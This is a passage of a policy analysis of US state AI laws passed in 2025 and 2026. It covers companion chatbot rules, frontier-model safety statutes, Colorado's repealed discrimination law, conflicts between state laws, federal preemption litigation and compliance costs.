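The sorting leaves out older and more general laws, so it understates the burden on companies. Every state already prohibits discrimination, and an employer that uses software to discriminate is liable whether or not the statute mentions AI. Connecticut's SB 1295, which revised the state's privacy code in 2025, lets consumers opt out of profiling that feeds certain automated decisions. Hayden reports that it also requires companies to assess the impact of such profiling and to disclose what data they use to train AI models. MultiState's list of 26 includes no law from Connecticut. Critics who cite the 26 as the whole burden therefore leave out rules that may cost companies more than several of the laws on the list.

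### The change of subjects in 2026

In 2026 states turned toward particular products and uses, most clearly companion chatbots. The two states that acted on them in 2025 were both under Democratic control. Of the 14 that followed in the first half of 2026, Brennen reports, eight were under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. Tennessee and Idaho also restricted AI systems that present themselves as mental health professionals.

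Republican states such as Iowa and Democratic states such as Washington also passed new laws on health insurers' use of AI. Brennen counted at least six. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counts more than 280 health-related AI bills for the year, of which 29 had become law in 20 states. Seven of those states had regulated consumer chatbots.

Pricing was a newer subject for state laws. Maryland became the first state to ban "surveillance pricing", in which a seller uses a customer's personal data to set the price for that customer. MultiState's *Weekly Updates* (2026) record more than 100 related bills during the year and report that the laws typically exempt loyalty programs and discounts. Nebraska and Connecticut passed laws on AI-driven dynamic pricing, in which prices adjust automatically to changing conditions.

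The number of data center laws hardly changed, with 28 by July 2026 and 27 by the same date in 2025, but their content did. Brennen writes that for 15 years states had done little about data centers except give them tax breaks. Now Oklahoma requires electric companies to set rates that make large users pay the costs they cause, Idaho limits where data centers can buy cooling water, and Washington has withdrawn a tax exemption. These laws affect what AI companies pay for computing, though they regulate buildings and utilities rather than AI systems. Brennen thinks the exceptions for child safety and data centers in President Trump's executive order may have steered legislators toward both subjects, but says each would probably have attracted attention anyway.

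Deepfake law has also begun to regulate companies. Minnesota now prohibits online services from providing tools that turn pictures of people into fake nudes, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. Counting this law with ordinary deepfake crimes would obscure the fact that it bans a product. Employers also have new duties. Connecticut will require them to tell job applicants when they use AI, and California's "No Robo Bosses Act" requires a human review before an employer fires someone based on an AI system's output.

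These changes make the 2025 proportions a poor guide to 2026. Brennen counted 109 AI laws by July, and about 20 of them, or 18 percent, cover companion chatbots or health insurers, not counting any laws on pricing, hiring or professional licensing. In MultiState's 2025 breakdown, private-sector mandates of every kind made up 19 percent. The comparison is rough because the two trackers define an AI law differently, but the share of new laws that bind companies has very probably risen.

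## Whether the laws differ or conflict from state to state

Dean Ball favors federal preemption, but he does not base his case on the number of bills. In Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), published two weeks into the year, he repeats that the vast majority of the 2025 bills were harmless. He argues that 2026 is different because so many of the new bills would impose real duties that he can no longer cover them all himself, and because bills on the same topic take several different approaches.

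### Three ways state law can develop

Ball thinks state lawmaking tends to end in one of three ways. States may converge on a common standard, as they have in areas of law that are now nearly identical everywhere. They may settle on a handful of frameworks, the strictest of which usually becomes the national norm, as he thinks happens in data privacy law. Or they may produce a true patchwork, with rules too different to sort into a few types. Ball wrote that it was too early to be sure, but that a true patchwork was "perhaps even likely".

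Ball's examples show how much "transparency" bills can vary. A New York bill would make news organizations tell their staff and readers when they use generative AI. A Rhode Island bill would make health insurers disclose which AI systems they use and how long employees spend reviewing cases. A Missouri bill would require anyone who shares a picture "created or modified" with AI to label it. Ball thinks that wording might cover a photograph taken with a modern camera's autofocus.

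These were all proposals, and most proposals fail, so the laws states went on to enact are a better test of Ball's prediction. Of the bills he discussed, Engine lists at least two as law by June: Washington's HB 2225 on companion chatbots, which he considered a decent starting point, and Tennessee's SB 1493, which he called "morally disgusting".

### Frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law to reduce the risk of a catastrophe caused by a frontier model. California's SB 53 took effect first, in January 2026. It requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report incidents and protect employees who blow the whistle (Center Forward, 2026). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that a risk counts as catastrophic if it could lead to more than fifty deaths or over a billion dollars in damage. Developers must update their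 safety frameworks every year and publish a report on a model's capabilities before releasing it.

New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act that Engine describes as closely aligned with SB 53. Illinois then adopted similar transparency rules in SB 315 and added independent audits from 2028. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills and foreign rules up to June 2026 and found four recurring measures. It also found that the most demanding bills had failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice had become law.

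Some differences remain. The Paypers reports that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. A developer that discovers an incident at noon on June 1 must therefore report it to New York by noon on June 4 and to California by June 16. It can meet both deadlines by reporting to both states by noon on June 4, but it then loses up to 12 days of investigation before writing to California, and it may have to fill in two forms. If the states define an incident differently, the developer can report anything that meets either definition. These differences add work, but neither law stops a company from obeying the other.

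The Illinois audits work the same way, since neither California nor New York prohibits developers from hiring auditors. The states have largely converged on frontier models, and where they differ, a company can follow the strictest law. OpenAI seems comfortable with this. Engine reports that the company endorsed the Illinois bill and described the process as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that everyone else follows.

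Engine objects that rules written for the largest developers still affect the startups that build on their models. That could happen if developers pass on costs or restrict how customers use a model. But New York's law covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it doesn't require these startups to publish a safety framework or buy an audit.

### Companion chatbots

The first two states to regulate companion chatbots, California and New York, passed laws in 2025 that differ in several details.

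| Subject | California (SB 243) | New York | What satisfies both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that the chatbot is not human | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always to known minors | At the start of an interaction, at most once a day | Tell every user at the start |
| Reminders in long conversations | Every three hours for known minors, with a suggestion to take a break | Every three hours for all users | Remind everyone every three hours, and suggest a break |
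| Users who talk of suicide | A published protocol, including referral to crisis services | A protocol, including referral to crisis services | One published protocol |
| Age checks | None, though extra duties apply to known minors | None | No check, with extra protection for known minors |

A company can therefore offer one product in both states. Most of the 14 later laws that Brennen counted build on these two, so the states appear to be converging. Washington, for instance, requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and to respond to users who express thoughts of self-harm.

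The newer laws differ more in their coverage and enforcement. Georgia's SB 540 covers chatbots embedded in other platforms, with no exemption, so a company could have duties there for a product that other states' laws don't cover. Oregon's SB 1546 lets individuals sue. Engine calls it the first chatbot law to do so, although California's SB 243 already gave injured users that right. The right to sue matters to a small company even if the duties are familiar, because individuals can sue over a minor mistake that a state attorney general might ignore.

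Stricter reminder rules would be easy to combine with the existing ones. A Florida bill that Ball describes would have required a reminder every 60 minutes, and a chatbot that complied would also meet any three-hour rule. Ball objects that the reminders are pointless because there is little evidence that users mistake chatbots for people. If he is right, a company that followed the strictest state's rule nationwide would annoy users in every state for no benefit.

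Age checks could further increase the differences between states' laws. Michigan's Senate passed a bill in April that would require chatbot providers to verify users' ages and limit what they offer to children. Ball expects courts to strike down most such requirements under the First Amendment, because minors also have a right to receive speech. A court may throw out a state's law a year after a company builds an age check to comply with it.

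Tennessee is the most extreme case. Engine says SB 1493 makes it a Class A felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support, lets victims seek $150,000 in damages, and lets courts order a company to shut down or retrain a model. This description closely resembles the January bill that Ball thought unconstitutional, and it may not match the law as passed, since legislatures often soften such bills first. If the description is accurate, following the strictest state would mean giving up much of what a chatbot does, everywhere, because a company cannot easily train a separate model for each state. Tennessee also enacted SB 1700, which only commissions a study of how to regulate chatbots.

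The basic duties in state chatbot laws have converged, but no single state is strictest on everything. New York requires more reminders, Georgia covers more products and Tennessee apparently restricts training. Chatbot law therefore does not fit neatly into any of Ball's three outcomes. A company that wants one national product has to draw its rules from several statutes and recheck them each year. Jones reports that California enacted several more bills on chatbots and digital replicas in 2026.

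### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

For two years Colorado's SB 205 was the standard example of a burdensome state AI law. It would have required companies that used AI in important decisions to run risk management programs, assess their systems' impact and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Many people expected other states to copy it, but similar bills failed almost everywhere in 2025, and Colorado delayed its own law.

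Colorado's original AI law never took effect. On May 14, 2026, Governor Polis signed SB 189, which repealed the law and replaced it with a narrower one based on notice and disclosure. The new law takes effect in January 2027, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) still advises companies to prepare if they use automated tools for decisions about jobs, loans, insurance, health care or education.

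Colorado's original law therefore caused uncertainty and some wasted preparation, but companies never had to reconcile its requirements with another state's. New York's Senate passed a similar bill in 2026, with independent audits of high-risk systems, and sent it to the Assembly in June. States have also addressed some of the same concerns in laws on particular uses. Colorado, for example, now requires a qualified person to make the final decision when AI recommends that a health insurer deny coverage. A hospital software company might well prefer one broad statute to a dozen narrower ones.

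### Different definitions of the same terms

Even states that want the same thing may define it differently. In *AI Watermarking* (2026), Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues examined how legislators write about labeling and tracing AI-generated content. They searched public trackers for documents from January 2022 to January 2025 and found 43 bills and laws: 32 from states, ten from Congress, and the European Union's AI Act. Two researchers then classified the texts by what they covered, what they required and how they used technical terms.

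Six of the bills did not define AI. Others defined "AI" in a way that specialists would reserve for generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. "Watermarking" sometimes meant a hidden pattern that only software can detect, and sometimes any method of tracing where content came from. "Disclosure" could mean a label that a user adds to a post or a signal that the AI company builds into the output. But Fábrega and colleagues found that legislators used "content provenance" very consistently to mean embedded information about a file's origin and history.

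Only seven of the 43 had become law, and one of those was the EU's. The study is therefore good evidence that legislators draft inconsistently, but weak evidence that companies face inconsistent laws. Where enacted laws do use different definitions, a company can often meet the broadest one, for example by adding both a visible label and a hidden mark. It first has to pay someone to work out which definition is broadest, and lawyers may disagree because the terms are so loose.

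### The search for a real conflict

Supporters of preemption often say that state laws contradict one another. In a letter to the Commerce Department, for instance, the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans warns of "a patchwork of conflicting, burdensome, and imprudent state regulations". Steven Adler asked people who make this claim to show him a real conflict.

The three groups of laws compared here include no known case of one state requiring what another forbids, though two combinations come fairly close.

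Colorado's original law would have held companies responsible for unintentional discrimination, where a system produces worse results for one group. Texas prohibits using AI to discriminate intentionally. A company that evened out its results by treating applicants differently by race might have complied with Colorado's law but violated Texas's. But it could have looked for a remedy that ignored race, such as dropping a criterion that did not predict job performance. Colorado repealed its law before companies had to comply with it.

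California and New York require a chatbot operator to respond when a user talks about suicide, while Tennessee, according to Engine, makes it a crime to train AI to give emotional support. A company could probably comply with all three states' laws by having the chatbot refer the user to a crisis line and say little else, though that might be worse for the user.

The Trump administration alleges a different conflict, between state and federal law. In the summer of 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement on state laws that make companies alter an AI system's truthful output. The FTC (2026) named Colorado's law and called such laws "impliedly preempted" to the extent that they conflict with a federal scheme. Arnold & Porter reads the proposal as a threat even to the narrower replacement. Yet Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement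 Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out that, under the proposal, a company might be able to obey both governments by telling users, clearly and persistently, that it designed the system to put compliance with state law ahead of the accuracy they might expect. Such a notice would be awkward to put on a product, but if it works, companies could avoid the conflict.

A badly drafted state law can also be impossible to obey even if no other state regulates AI. One New York bill that Ball discusses would make health insurers hand over the algorithms and training data of the AI they use, but an insurer that licenses a model from OpenAI does not have them.

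### The Commerce Department's list and the federal lawsuits

The Commerce Department was supposed to settle some of this with a review of "onerous" state AI laws, which President Trump's executive order called for by March 11, 2026. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found on April 24 that the department had neither completed nor announced the review. In a June 22 commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom wrote that it was still unpublished, so no official list of such laws existed at that point. It is unclear whether the department has published one since.

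AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* states that the review came out on March 11 and named several laws, including Colorado's and SB 53. Axios and Jung contradict this, and they are more reliable on this point. The wiki probably mistook the deadline for a publication date.

The administration has so far supported a company's lawsuits in court. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Colorado on April 9 to block SB 205, the only state AI law the executive order named. On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the case. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by making companies prevent unintentional disparities while permitting some discrimination in favor of diversity. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to hold off on enforcing the law, and a court order followed three days later.

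Jung calls this the first win for the department's AI Litigation Task Force, which it set up in January. But Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request for an injunction. So the pause appears to have come from this agreement, and the legislature repealed the law before a judge decided whether it was constitutional.

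In June, ABC News reported that the White House had shown no sign of suing a state. That is hard to reconcile with the Colorado case, unless ABC meant only lawsuits that the government starts. Jung thinks those would be harder to win. Each suit can also challenge only one law.

The second case concerns Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nudes. xAI sued in July, according to ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026). In August, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Justice Department had filed in support of the company while a federal judge considered an injunction. The White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children, and many people would put a ban on nudification tools in that category. States have won at least one early ruling elsewhere.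 Engine reports that a federal court declined to block California's law on disclosing training data after a major developer challenged it.

Neither case the Justice Department joined is about a conflict between two states' laws. The Colorado complaint would have been just as strong if no other state had an AI law.

### What compliance costs

The industry's most plausible complaint is that complying with varying state laws is expensive. Engine says that a startup may have to meet different obligations in every state where it has users, and that this inconsistency is a bigger problem than any single rule. Jones says that inconsistent rules add to compliance costs and make it harder to develop new technology. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* calls fragmentation "a tax on experimentation".

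None of them gives data on what companies have spent or estimates what they will spend. Their claims rest on reasoning about incentives, which is sensible but cannot show how much extra a company pays because states disagree.

To measure that, researchers would need to separate the cost of the first law from the cost of each later one. A chatbot company that already has a suicide protocol for New York spends little to use it in Washington, but it may spend a good deal if Georgia's law covers a customer service tool it had never treated as a companion. A count that adds one law for each state would miss this difference in spending.

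The same distinction matters for preemption. Ball argues that Congress cannot remove these laws piece by piece and has to preempt broadly. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, is much narrower. Jung reports that it would block state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, and only for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how companies offer and use AI. It would probably displace much of the frontier model legislation, on which the states already largely agree, and leave most of the chatbot rules in place.
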